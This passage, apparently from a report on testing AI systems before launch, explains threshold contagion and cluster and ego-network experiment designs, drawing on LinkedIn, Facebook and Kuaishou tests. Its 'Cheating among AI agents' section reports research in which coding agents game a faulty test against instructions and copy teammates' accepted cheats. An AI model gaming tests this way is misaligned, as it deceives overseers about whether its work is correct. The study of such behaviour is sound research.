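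A treatment that merely lowers people's thresholds, or raises their chance of adopting, is more dangerous to test on a small scale. In Granovetter's second crowd, only one person acts. Suppose an AI system lowers each user's threshold by one. If everyone has the system, the two people with threshold 2 now need to see only one rioter, and the whole crowd joins in. If a test gives the system to one person chosen at random, it finds no effect, because there is a 98% chance that nothing changes and a 2% chance that everyone joins, treated or not.

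The same thing can happen in a large population where no single person matters. Suppose that people respond to how common a behaviour is in the population as a whole, and that their thresholds have Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, just below the critical value. About 4% of people then have the behaviour. An AI system lowers the threshold of each of its users by a single percentage point. Applying Granovetter's rule until the spread settles gives these results:

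| Treated share | People with the behaviour | Difference between treated and control users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | none to measure |
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.8 points |
| 30% | 5.4% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | nearly 100% | close to 0 |
| 100% | nearly 100% | none to measure |

The launch effect is 96 percentage points, but a test on 1% of users finds an effect of 0.8 points. To detect an effect that small reliably, the developer would need about 11,000 people in each group, a hundred times the median size of the AI trials that Paskov and colleagues looked at. The population tips when about a third of users have the system. Until then, the difference between the groups grows slightly, so Trencséni's warning sign, a shrinking difference, does not appear in time.

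The first weeks after a full launch would also give little warning. Under the same rule, the behaviour spreads from 4% of people to 7.6% after five rounds and 12% after eight. It then reaches 26% in the tenth round and over 99% in the twelfth.

This population was already close to tipping before the system arrived. In a population further from tipping, a one-point change would do little, and the small test would be roughly right. But the test gives nearly the same result in both populations, so it is hard to tell from the result which kind is being tested.

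### An experiment with an online health community

To test whether real behaviour needs this kind of reinforcement, Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each a fixed set of six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He randomly assigned each person to a network and a position in it. People had the same number of buddies in both types of network, but their buddies were also buddies of one another in the clustered networks and rarely were in the random ones. The behaviour was registering for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could see. One starting person in each network sent the first invitations, and whenever a participant registered, their buddies received an email about it. Participants could not talk to each other.

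Centola ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each, for three weeks. On average, 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third raised the chance again, but by less. Further emails had no significant effect, but few people received that many. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email later returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

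The experiment is good evidence against ordinary contagion, in which each contact has its own separate chance of passing the behaviour on. Under ordinary contagion, the behaviour should have spread better in the random networks, where fewer invitations go to people who have already had one, but it spread better in the clustered networks. Centola assigned positions at random, so similar people clustering together cannot explain this result. The greater effect of two emails than one is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary contagion would produce it too.

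Centola's experiment doesn't show a strict threshold either. Each network had one starting person, so nobody would have registered if everyone had needed two invitations. People seem to have had some chance of registering after one invitation and a larger chance after two. Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for behaviour that is harder to adopt than registering on a website, such as dieting or getting vaccinated, but the experiment did not test this.

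### Noisy thresholds and long ties

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who respond in this less rigid way. In their model, someone with threshold T who sees L percent of the group taking part does so with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a smaller m means more randomness. The probability is one half when L equals T, and people who have joined can drop out again. At m = 0.2, someone with threshold 2 who sees one rioter in a crowd of 100 joins with a probability of 45%. The missing person with threshold 1, who made all the difference in Granovetter's crowd, hardly matters any more.

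A little randomness of this kind made group outcomes more predictable in the simulations, because they no longer depended on small chance differences in who was present. A developer would therefore not need to know every user's threshold exactly. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that behaviour could start by itself in groups with too few people willing to go first. Both effects were much stronger in larger groups, so a behaviour that never started in a small pilot could still start in the full population.

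Noise also weakens the argument that long ties do little to spread such behaviour. Suppose that people on the ring occasionally adopt after seeing only one adopter. A tie to the far side can then produce a single adopter there, and one more chance adoption nearby is enough to start the spread afresh. How often this happens depends on how likely people are to adopt below their threshold. A developer therefore could not assume that a behaviour which needs reinforcement will stay within the close-knit community where it began.

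### Cheating among AI agents

The most direct evidence from AI systems comes from agents that influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returns the answer the faulty test expects. Agents could instead submit honest code that failed the test, or report the problem. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had counted as accepted.

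One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Cheating doesn't seem to need several contacts to spread here. The first cheat had by far the largest effect, and later ones added less than they would under ordinary contagion. If each cheat had separately persuaded the same fraction of the remaining gpt-5.6-terra agents, the rise from 17% to 58% after the first cheat would imply about 89% after three, but Vaid observed 68%. Some agents did not respond to others' cheating at all. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

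Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, but not whether that work had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap is weaker evidence than the experiment with the records, because Vaid did not randomly assign which neighbours cheated, beyond the planted agent, and because cheating depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

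Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. This is the opposite of Centola's result and fits ordinary contagion, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. Together with the effect of a single cheat, it suggests that agents could pick up cheating from one exposure. A developer who tested each agent alone would still miss this, and Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. The experiment doesn't show whether people copy AI-related behaviour as readily, since all the subjects were AI agents and all the tasks were programming problems.

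### Estimating thresholds before a release

Thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before the behaviour occurs, as Granovetter acknowledged, and the same person can have different thresholds in different situations. Afterwards, researchers can estimate thresholds from the order in which people adopted the behaviour. Someone who adopted it after 30 others had a threshold of about 30, unless they adopted it late for an unrelated reason.

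Granovetter describes how Dozier tried to apply such estimates to new places, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages began family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did better than standard methods only when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. Even that result needs caution, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women adopted. A developer with a new kind of AI system may have no records from earlier deployments to use for such estimates.

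Records of past spread can also suggest a threshold where none exists. In *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 20 people in which each contact passed on a behaviour at a rate that was constant within a group but differed between groups, for instance because of local norms. Groups with more adopters tended to have higher rates. When the researchers pooled the data, the chance of adopting therefore seemed to jump once enough people in a group had adopted, although no group had a threshold.

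A developer's usage records could show the same false threshold if they pool workplaces where people readily copy a colleague's use of AI with workplaces where they don't. Telling a false threshold from a real one requires data on what makes the workplaces differ, or an experiment that randomly assigns exposure, as Centola's did.

Analysts of network experiments must also decide what fraction of a person's contacts must have the treatment before that person's outcome can be used to estimate what would happen if everyone were treated. Thiyageswaran and colleagues note that experts find this fraction hard to specify and that a wrong choice can bias the result. If it is too low, the analysis includes people who have felt only part of the influence, while if it is too high, few people qualify and the estimate becomes imprecise. Their method chooses the fraction from the experiment's own data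 using a linear model, and it still worked in their tests when the true response was not linear. However, it needs people in the experiment who have many treated contacts, and a small individually randomized test has almost none.

Near a tipping point, small errors in such estimates can greatly change the predicted outcome. In the population with the bell-shaped thresholds, the behaviour stops at 4% of people when the average threshold is 25%, but spreads to nearly everyone when it is 24%.

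## Experiments that assign whole groups

A developer does not need to estimate thresholds if the test reproduces the conditions of a full launch on a small scale. Cluster randomization does this by giving the system to everyone in some groups and to no one in others. Suppose that in the earlier population, whose thresholds average 25%, pupils respond to how common a behaviour is in their own school. If a developer gives the AI system to every pupil in 1% of schools, the behaviour spreads to nearly everyone in those schools and stays at about 4% in the rest. The difference of 96 percentage points is the launch effect. Giving the system to 1% of the pupils in every school would again show an effect of only 0.8 points. Cluster randomization works reliably here only if the schools are large, because in a small school a few unusual pupils can determine whether the behaviour spreads, as in Granovetter's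 crowd.

### Ready-made groups

Sometimes the groups already exist. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) mentions villages that try different loan policies, hospitals with different hand-washing procedures and schools with different curricula. Workplaces could also serve as groups. *Designing A/B tests in a collaboration network* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2018) gives Google's cloud-computing platform as a case where effects on treated users can spill over to their peers. The developer of an AI office assistant could give it to whole companies.

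Comparing treated groups with control groups gives the launch effect if people influence only others in their own group, an assumption statisticians call partial interference. Influence within a group can take any form, so the developer doesn't need to know who influences whom or whether the influences are additive.

The comparison also captures decisions that a group makes as a whole. If a school stops setting essays as homework, the change affects all its pupils, so its effect shows up in a comparison between treated and control schools but not in one between pupils at the same school. A rule change by a national exam board would affect treated and control schools alike, so its effect would not show up in either comparison.

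Karrer and colleagues give another reason to assign whole clusters, which is that some features work only when both people have them. A small test that randomizes individuals creates few such pairs, so the feature looks less useful than it is. Assigning pairs helps only a little, since each person can then use the feature with just one friend. In a treated cluster, many of a user's contacts have it.

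### Finding groups in a network

The users of a social network rarely fall into separate groups. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, proposed building the groups from the network itself. Their method has six steps:

1. Obtain the ties. The developer needs a record of who is connected to whom, such as friend lists or message counts.
2. Partition the network into clusters, so that as many ties as possible run inside clusters.
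3. Toss a coin for each cluster, and give the system to everyone in it or to no one.
4. Choose an exposure condition, a rule for when a person counts as living in the treated or the untreated world. The simplest rule is that the person and all their friends must have the same assignment.
5. Calculate each person's probability of meeting the condition, and weight the outcomes of those who meet it by the inverse of that probability.
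6. Subtract the weighted average for the untreated world from the weighted average for the treated world.

Individual assignment fails at the fourth step because it rarely gives the system to both a person and all their friends. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each person gets the system, the chance that someone with 10 friends gets it along with all of them is 1 in 2,048, since all 11 coins must land the same way. Among a million such users, this would happen to about 490. If the developer treats only 1% of users, the chance falls to 1 in 10²², so in practice it would happen to nobody.

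When a developer randomly assigns whole clusters, the chance that a person and all their friends are treated depends on how many clusters they belong to, not on how many friends the person has. If a person and their 10 friends belong to two clusters, the chance is 1 in 4 when a fair coin decides each cluster's assignment and 1 in 10,000 when the developer treats 1% of clusters.

The weights in the fifth step correct for the fact that some people meet the condition much more often than others. Someone deep inside a cluster, whose friends all belong to it too, lives in a fully treated circle half the time. Someone whose circle touches five clusters does so one time in 32. An unweighted average would mostly describe people with small or close-knit circles. Inverse-probability weighting counts the person deep inside the cluster twice and the person touching five clusters 32 times, so that each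 also represents similar people who missed the condition. For n people, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [tᵢYᵢ / P(tᵢ = 1) − cᵢYᵢ / P(cᵢ = 1)]

where Yᵢ is person i's outcome, tᵢ is 1 if they meet the condition for the treated world, and cᵢ is 1 if they meet it for the untreated world. Ugander and colleagues show that this estimate equals the launch effect on average, provided that the exposure condition is right. It uses only the people who meet the condition, as *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) points out, and discards everyone else's outcome.

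A looser rule keeps more people in the analysis but can bias the estimate. If seven treated friends out of 10 are enough, about 1 person in 12 meets the condition for the treated world even with individual assignment. Ugander and colleagues accept that a little bias may be worth the gain in precision, and Thiyageswaran and colleagues tried to settle the trade-off from the data.

Even the strict rule covers only a person's friends, not the friends' friends. In the posting example, where having a feature directly adds 5 posts and the launch effect is 10, individual assignment with the strict rule would give an estimate of 7.5 posts, made up of the direct 5 and another 2.5 from the first round of influence from friends. Later rounds would cancel out. If influence were stronger and the launch effect were 50 posts, the estimate would be only 9.5. Clusters reduce this error as well, because a friend's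 friends are often in the same cluster. Ugander and colleagues also define stricter conditions, under which the treated friends must themselves have enough treated friends, and so on, but far fewer people meet them.

### Keeping the weights under control

Large weights make an estimate imprecise, because the result then depends on the few people who happen to meet the condition. Ugander and colleagues proved that, with individual assignment, the variance of the weighted estimate is at least

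(Y²/n) × [1/p^(d+1) + 1/(1 − p)^(d+1) − 2]

where p is the treated share, d is the number of friends each person has, and Y is the smallest outcome anyone has. This minimum grows exponentially with d. For a million users with 20 friends each, a fair coin and 200 posts a month per user, the standard error, or typical chance error, would be at least 410 posts. The launch effect that the test is looking for is 10.

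Clusters avoid this only if each person's circle touches few of them. Ugander and colleagues gave a procedure that guarantees this in certain networks. It picks a person as the centre of a cluster, excludes everyone within two steps from being a centre, and repeats until nobody is left to pick. Everyone then joins the nearest centre. The guarantee applies to networks where, for some constant κ and every r of at least 1, the number of people within r + 1 steps of any person is at most κ times the number within r steps. If everyone in such a network has the same number of friends, no circle touches more than κ³ clusters, regardless of what that number is. The variance then grows at most in proportion to the number of friends.

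Larger clusters do not always make the estimate more precise. Ugander and colleagues worked out the variance for a large ring in which each person has two friends, one on each side, and everyone responds equally to the treatment. Clusters of three, the size of one person and their friends, worked best, cutting the variance by 36% compared with individual assignment. Clusters of ten cut it by only 1%. In larger clusters more people meet the condition, but they meet it together, so each person adds less information.

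Even if a fixed set of clusters works well overall, it also leaves someone with connections in many clusters, and that person gets a very large weight. Ugander and Yin (2020), in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization*, solved this by drawing the clusters at random. In their example, one clustering gives person u a 1 in 2 chance of meeting the condition and person v a 1 in 32 chance, and another reverses these chances. With either clustering, the two people contribute 2 + 32 = 34 to the variance. If a coin toss decides which clustering to use, each person's chance becomes the average of 1/2 and 1/32, about 27%, and their combined contribution falls to about 7.5.

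The change matters because κ can be large in real networks. In Facebook networks of college students, Ugander and Yin found that it was typically 25% to 50% of the largest number of friends anyone had. The earlier upper limit on the variance grows exponentially with κ, so it is of little use for these networks. With random clusters, the limit grows only as a power of κ. Random clusters also reduced the error substantially in their simulations. They require more computation, because the developer has to estimate each person's probability by generating many clusterings.

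### How much of the launch effect clusters recover

Platforms often skip the exposure condition and compare everyone in treated clusters with everyone in control clusters. This keeps the whole sample, but people with friends in other clusters can be exposed to both treatment and control. The portion of the launch effect that the comparison captures depends on φ, the share of ties inside clusters.

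Trencséni derived the relation for the linear posting model, in which a treatment directly adds Δλ posts and the amplification νρ sets how much of each round of influence carries over to the next. Let D be the difference between treated and control users. Friends in other clusters are the same mix of treated and untreated for both groups, so their influence cancels out. Friends in the same cluster share the person's assignment, so they differ by D too and pass on a fraction νρ of it. This gives

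D = Δλ + νρφD, and therefore D = Δλ/(1 − νρφ)

The launch effect is Δλ/(1 − νρ), so the share of it that the test recovers is

(1 − νρ)/(1 − νρφ)

With νρ = 0.5 and a direct effect of 5 posts, the launch effect is 10. A test with φ = 0 is an individually randomized test and finds 5. With half of all ties inside clusters it finds 6.7, or two thirds, and with 80% inside it finds 8.3, or five sixths. Stronger influence leaves much more to recover:

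| Share of ties inside clusters (φ) | Share recovered at νρ = 0.5 | Share recovered at νρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 69% |

Clusters therefore help least, in relative terms, where the individually randomized test has the largest error. At νρ = 0.9, a developer who keeps half of all ties inside clusters still misses more than four fifths of the launch effect. As with individual assignment, treating a larger share of the population doesn't change the result.

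The achievable φ depends on the network. Trencséni partitioned simulated networks into clusters of 1,000 people. The share of ties that stayed inside clusters was 90% in a network with built-in communities, 83% in a ring-like network where friends tend to live close together, and only 17% or 18% in purely random networks and networks with hubs. At νρ = 0.5, a φ of 17% or 18% raises the share recovered from 50% to about 55% by the formula, which is accurate only for networks without hubs.

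φ can also fall during the test if the product creates new ties. When Trencséni simulated a feature that leads people to add friends, the cluster test still captured most of its effect as long as the new friends were friends of friends in a network with communities. When they were strangers from anywhere in the network, the share it captured fell as fast as in an individually randomized test, although it remained higher.

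### What clustering costs

People in the same cluster tend to be alike, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand people assigned separately. For clusters of m people, the variance of a simple comparison rises by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation is 0 if people in a cluster are no more alike than people in different clusters, and 1 if their outcomes are identical. Suppose a developer tests an AI tutor in 20 schools with 500 pupils each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 26, so the 10,000 pupils give about as much precision as 385 pupils assigned individually. Doubling the number of pupils per school would raise this only to 393, whereas doubling the number of schools would raise it to 771.

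In very large clusters, even a tiny correlation between members' outcomes can greatly increase the standard error. *Detecting Network Effects* (Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2017) describes a LinkedIn experiment that assigned 10% of users individually and another 10% in clusters of about 14,600. The standard error was 8.7 times larger with clusters, a design effect of about 75. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of only 0.005 is enough to produce an effect of that size.

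Whether clustering reduces total error depends on the size of the test. In the posting example with νρ = 0.5, an individually randomized test estimates an effect of 5 posts instead of 10. If its standard error is 1 post, its typical total error, combining bias and chance, is about 5.1 posts. Clusters with φ = 0.5 reduce the bias to 3.3 posts. With a design effect of 11, the total error falls to 4.7, but with a design effect of 26 it rises to 6.1. If the test had 100 times as many users, chance would matter much less, and even a design effect of 26 would leave a total error of 3.4, compared with 5.0 for individual assignment. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can therefore use clusters whose design effect would be too large for a small pilot.

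Trencséni's simulations show the same trade-off. Assigning whole clusters reduced the total error in networks with communities or close-knit friendships, but barely helped in random networks. In networks with hubs, large clusters increased the total error because they added random variation without keeping many more ties within clusters.

With few clusters, the treated and control groups can also differ in the kinds of people they contain. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (Fatemi and Zheleva, 2020) gives the example of a treated cluster made up mainly of Democrats from Oklahoma and a control cluster mainly of Republicans from New York. In one of the paper's datasets, using two clusters instead of 1,000 more than doubled the difference between the groups' characteristics, but reduced the error from spillover by about three quarters. Such differences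 between groups average out over many random assignments, but a developer makes only one. Fatemi and Zheleva propose matching similar clusters in pairs and treating one of each pair. Pairing clusters does not cause the bias that pairing caused among friends, as long as the paired clusters have few ties to each other.

Researchers at the platforms disagree about whether clusters should be equal in size. Saveski and colleagues insisted on equal clusters, because large clusters of similar users can otherwise dominate one side of the comparison. Karrer and colleagues divided a network of about two billion nodes both ways and found that unequal clusters kept far more ties within clusters. After a statistical adjustment for users' earlier behaviour, unequal clusters gave estimates about as precise as equal ones did, so Karrer and colleagues prefer unequal clusters.

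### Tests at LinkedIn, Facebook and Kuaishou

A developer can check whether clustering was necessary by running a cluster test and an individually assigned test at the same time. Saveski and colleagues divided LinkedIn's users into clusters, then randomly chose which clusters to assign as whole groups and which to split by assigning each member individually. Without interference, both tests estimate the same effect, so a large gap between their results is a sign of interference. The method requires no theory of how people influence each other. Facebook runs a version of it by default in its network experiments, according to Karrer and colleagues. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has also run such parallel tests.

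| Change tested | Outcome | Individual assignment | Cluster assignment | Ties inside clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn feed ranking, August 2016 | Sessions with active use of the feed (scaled) | 0.056 | 0.077 | 29% |
| LinkedIn feed ranking, November 2016 | Sessions with active use of the feed (scaled) | 0.21 | 0.54 | 21% |
| Facebook Stories reply button | Emoji replies received | +0.7% | −6.4% | about 40% |
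| Facebook job listings | Applications to jobs that had none | +71.8% | +49.7% | geographic areas |
| Kuaishou sharing features | Videos shared | +7.8% | +26.6% | 45% |

LinkedIn's results are the least certain. The August test covered 20% of all users for two weeks, and the gap between the two estimates could easily have been chance. The November test covered 36% for four weeks, and Saveski and colleagues report significant interference (p = 0.048), but only after subtracting each user's earlier activity to reduce random variation. This is hard to reconcile with the published figures, because the adjustment shrank both the gap and its standard deviation by a factor of 1.8, which should have left the p-value unchanged at 0.26. The cluster estimate was higher in both tests, but this is only weak evidence that active users give their contacts more to respond to.

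Facebook tested a new design for Stories, its short-lived photo and video posts, that hid most emoji replies behind a single icon. Viewers sent 24% fewer emoji replies and 11% more text replies, and the test that assigned individuals detected this as well as the test that assigned clusters of users. The results differed for the people who had posted the stories. In the individual test, posters received replies from both treated and control viewers, and there was no clear change in the number of replies they received. The cluster test found that posters received 6.4% fewer emoji replies and 2% more text replies, and that 0.25% fewer people posted stories each day.

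Even the cluster test probably understated the effect on these people. Each reply has a sender and a recipient, so after a full launch the number of emoji replies received should fall by about as much as the number sent, or 24%. The cluster test found a drop roughly a quarter of that size, because about 60% of ties ran between clusters. Karrer and colleagues describe the individual test's effects on people who post as not significant, but that test did detect some effects, since three of its five confidence intervals exclude zero, including the one for the number of people posting each day.

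In the test of job listings, individual assignment overstated the effect. Facebook moved jobs with few applications higher up the list and counted applications to jobs that had none so far. When a treated user applied to a job first, a control user's later application to it didn't count, so the treatment lowered the control group's figure. Karrer and colleagues therefore assigned whole commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work. The estimated increase fell from 72% to 50%, a statistically significant difference, although the margin of error grew from 5 to 18 percentage points. Only this design could measure the effect on employers, who were 17% more likely to post another job, with a margin of error of almost 16 points. Assigning whole groups can reduce this kind of bias in other markets too. Su and Yan (2026), in *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*,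 credit work at the rental platform Airbnb with a reduction of 20% or more.

In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested changes meant to make Kuaishou users share more videos. They grouped about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, averaging 5,045 people and capped at 250,000. Their algorithm penalizes large clusters while building them, then splits any that exceed the cap by removing the least connected members. Two parallel tests on 2% of users compared the same changes, one assigning users individually and the other assigning whole clusters. The estimated effect on sharing was 3.4 times larger with clusters. Min and colleagues attribute the gap to users who receive a video and then share one in return.

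The linear model cannot explain a gap that large. According to its formula, the effect measured in a cluster test can be at most 1/(1 − φ) times the effect measured in an individual test, which is 1.8 times when 45% of shares stay inside clusters. Perhaps people respond much more strongly when both they and their friends have the new features, so the influences don't just add up. The two samples may also have differed by chance. Min and colleagues also report that, with clusters, 90% of the shares from treated users to others in the experiment went to treated users. That figure is little help in estimating φ because it leaves out shares to the 98% of users who were outside the experiment.

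Platforms can recover some of the precision they lose by assigning whole groups if they use data from before the test. Min and colleagues predicted each group's outcome from its earlier behaviour and analysed only the deviation from that prediction. After 28 days, this cut the variance of their estimate for user retention by 94%. The estimated increase in retention was 0.17% before the adjustment (confidence interval −0.32% to 0.66%) and 0.12% after it (just above zero to 0.24%).

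In the other work from 2026, Su and Yan describe how LinkedIn built clusters around individual members to reduce the share of interactions that cross between treatment and control from 30% to less than 10%.

### How often clustering changed the conclusion

In four of the five tests, individual and cluster assignment gave effects in the same direction that differed only in size. A team that launches whatever raises its main metric would have made the same decision either way. The exception is Facebook's reply button, where the individual test showed no clear change in the replies that people received and the cluster test showed a loss. Kuaishou's test may be a partial second exception. Min and colleagues write that only the cluster test detected an effect on retention, but their results table also marks the individual test's smaller effect as significant.

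Five tests cannot show how often this happens, especially since Karrer and colleagues chose the two from Facebook as illustrations. They expect that many product changes at Facebook and similar services don't need a cluster test, because interference is weak compared with the direct effect. They also think that teams often ignore interference because it is convenient to do so, rather than because they know it is small. Some Facebook engineers had made the opposite mistake, blaming interference for disappointing results in individual tests. A side-by-side test can check that claim too.

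*When Does Interference Matter* (2024) notes that most studies of interference have looked at how far estimates are from the truth, and few at whether the error leads a platform to launch the wrong thing. For a developer worried about harm, the size of an effect can matter even when its direction is clear. A team might accept a small increase in harm in return for a large benefit, but reject the same system if the increase were three times as large.

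## Experiments built around one person and their contacts

Graph clustering requires a record of who is connected to whom. Social media companies have this record, but a company that offers a chatbot may know nothing about its users' friends. An ego-network experiment requires much less data, because the developer only has to know the contacts of the individual people it chooses. Researchers call these people egos and their contacts alters.

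### Treating one person or treating their contacts

The basic design has five steps:

1. Choose the egos and list each one's contacts.
2. Leave out egos who know each other or share a contact, so that the circles don't overlap.
3. Toss a coin for each ego network.
4. If it lands heads, treat either the ego or all of the ego's contacts. If it lands tails, treat nobody.
5. Compare the networks that got heads with those that got tails. After treating egos, look at their contacts, and after treating contacts, look at the egos.

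Health researchers usually treat the ego, the person whose contacts are being studied. In some HIV-prevention trials, they train the ego, who then passes the advice on to sexual or drug-injection partners. *Design of egocentric network-based studies to estimate causal effects under interference* (Fang, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a trial can estimate. Comparing treated egos with untreated egos gives the direct effect, and comparing the contacts of the two groups gives the effect of having one treated contact instead of none.

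Giving the system to the contacts instead shows how the central person (the ego) responds when everyone around them has it. If the developer also gives it to the ego whenever the contacts get it, the comparison includes the effect of the ego's own use.

None of these comparisons gives the launch effect. In the earlier posting example, everyone has 20 friends, the feature directly adds 5 posts, and a full launch adds 10. Ignoring the little influence that returns to its source, the experiments would find:

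| Who gets the feature | Whose posts the experiment compares | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The ego | The ego's | 5 |
| The ego | Each contact's | 0.125 |
| All the contacts | The ego's | 2.5 |
| The ego and all the contacts | The ego's | 7.5 |
| Everyone (full launch) | Everyone's | 10 |

Treating the whole circle comes closest, but like the strict exposure condition, it misses influence that starts two or more steps away.

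A developer who treats only egos could try to estimate the launch effect of 7.5 by adding the direct effect to 20 times the effect on one contact. This works if influences add together. It fails for the pairs of friends who encourage each other, where the launch effect was 4 percentage points. Treating one friend in each pair gives a direct effect of 2 points and an effect on the other friend of 1, for a total of 3. The experiment misses the remaining point because no pair in it has two users. Fang and colleagues also define an "overall effect", which averages the effects on the ego and the contacts. In the pairs it would be 1.5 points, so despite its name it is not the launch effect.

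The choice between treating the ego and treating the contacts matters even more when behaviour has a threshold. In the earlier ring of 20 people, treating one ego changes nobody else, so the experiment shows no spillover, but treating all four of the ego's contacts makes the ego adopt.

### LinkedIn's ego clusters

When LinkedIn changes how it ranks posts, readers may like and comment more, which may encourage the posts' writers. As with Facebook's reply button, a test that assigns readers individually can't measure this effect, because every writer has both treated and control readers. Assigning ordinary clusters of members together was not much better, because few of LinkedIn's ties fell within a cluster.

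In *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn*, Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues (2019) treated the contacts of up to 200,000 egos, the members at the center of each cluster, and compared only the egos. This required about 10 million people. Each member can belong to only one cluster, so most egos lose some contacts to other egos. To make the egos resemble the membership as a whole, the algorithm picks them in turn from groups of members with different numbers of contacts. It rejects any ego who would lose too many contacts, then assigns the remaining contacts to the egos they interact with most.

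Lost contacts weaken the comparison. If egos lose 20% of their contacts and half of the lost ones get the treatment, 90% of a treated ego's contacts have it, compared with 10% of a control ego's. The gap between the two groups is then 80 percentage points instead of 100, so the experiment usually underestimates the effect.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues report three experiments on feed ranking. In one, about 80,000 people (the "egos") all kept the old ranking. Those whose contacts had the new ranking were 3.1% more engaged than those whose contacts didn't (p = 0.03). An earlier test had missed this benefit to other people. It had found that the new ranking made the people who had it 5% less engaged, but led them to like, comment and share 16% more. If the two engagement figures measure the same thing and can be added, a launch would still have reduced engagement by about 2%.

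Another experiment compared two rankings that had produced similar behaviour in the people who used them. Egos whose contacts had the new ranking liked, commented and shared 7% more. If the outcome were a harm, a test that measured only the ranking's users would miss it. However, the evidence is weak (p = 0.1). It is also weak in the third experiment, where showing less popular writers to more readers made egos 0.3% more likely to post (p = 0.09). LinkedIn advised its teams to consider any p-value below 0.1 because there are so few egos. Even with millions of people treated, the design could reliably detect only changes in visits of about 1.5% or more.

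Su and Duan (2023), in *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement*, raised the number of egos to about a million. They assigned writers to treatment or control, then placed each reader in the group whose writers that reader interacted with most. They found that the clusters deteriorate as people's habits change. When they built clusters from 28 days of likes, comments and shares, 11% of interactions crossed between treatment and control at the start, and an estimated 30% did two weeks later. With 90 days of data, the proportion rose only from 17% to 22%. Ego clusters are therefore better suited to effects that appear within weeks than to harms that build up over months.

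Su and Yan correct for the remaining crossings by dividing the measured effect by the difference in the share of treated contacts between treated and control egos. In one live test of the ranking shown to jobseekers, about 16% of interactions crossed over, so treated egos had 84% treated contacts and control egos had 16%. Dividing by this 68-point difference multiplies the measured effect by about 1.5. The correction assumes that each treated contact adds the same amount. The method also excludes the 0.1% of potential egos with the most contacts, so its results are least informative about how those people respond.

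Using more egos can also increase bias. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Ego Group Partition* that LinkedIn's original design can in practice use only about 1% of people as egos. Their method, developed at the Chinese technology company Tencent, lets the experimenter choose any number of egos. But as the number grows, egos share more contacts, and it becomes harder to ensure that each ego's contacts are all treated or all untreated.

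### Messages between two users

LinkedIn could not use clusters for private messages because it couldn't predict who would write to whom. In *A Method for Measuring Network Effects of One-to-One Communication Features*, Saint-Jacques, Sorenson and colleagues (2019) kept the ordinary individually randomized test but analyzed messages by whether the sender and the recipient had the new feature. If half of the members have it, comparing messages between two members who have it with messages between two who don't shows how a launch would change messaging.

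In tests that treated half of the members, this method estimated an average increase in messages of 1.56%, and the standard comparison estimated 1.0%. The gap was larger for a feature that showed a green dot on contacts who were online. Only members with the feature could see the dot, and only on others who had it. With half of the members treated, the standard comparison estimated an increase of 2.3% and this method 4.4%. With 85% treated, the estimates were 3.0% and 4.6%. This method's estimate hardly changed with the treated share, as it should if it measures the launch effect.

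The method assumes that the test doesn't affect messages between two control members. That assumption would be wrong if a control member who receives more messages then writes more to everyone. The method also works only for outcomes that belong to a pair of people, so a developer could use it to count messages written with an AI assistant, but not to measure loneliness.

### Using the contacts' outcomes as well

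LinkedIn's ego-cluster analysis ignores the outcomes of the contacts, who are most of the people in the experiment. Liu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design*, use everyone's outcome, at the price of a stronger assumption. They assume that

Y = α + βT + γq + ε

where T is 1 for a treated person and 0 for anyone else, q is the fraction of the person's contacts who are treated, and ε is random variation. The spillover effect is γ, and the launch effect is β + γ. A regression estimates both.

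Some ties between clusters are useful here. If everyone's contacts always had the same assignment as they did, q would equal T, and the regression could not separate β from γ. For n people, the variances are approximately

launch effect: (4σ²/n)(1 + r²/b)

spillover effect: (4σ²/n)(1/b)

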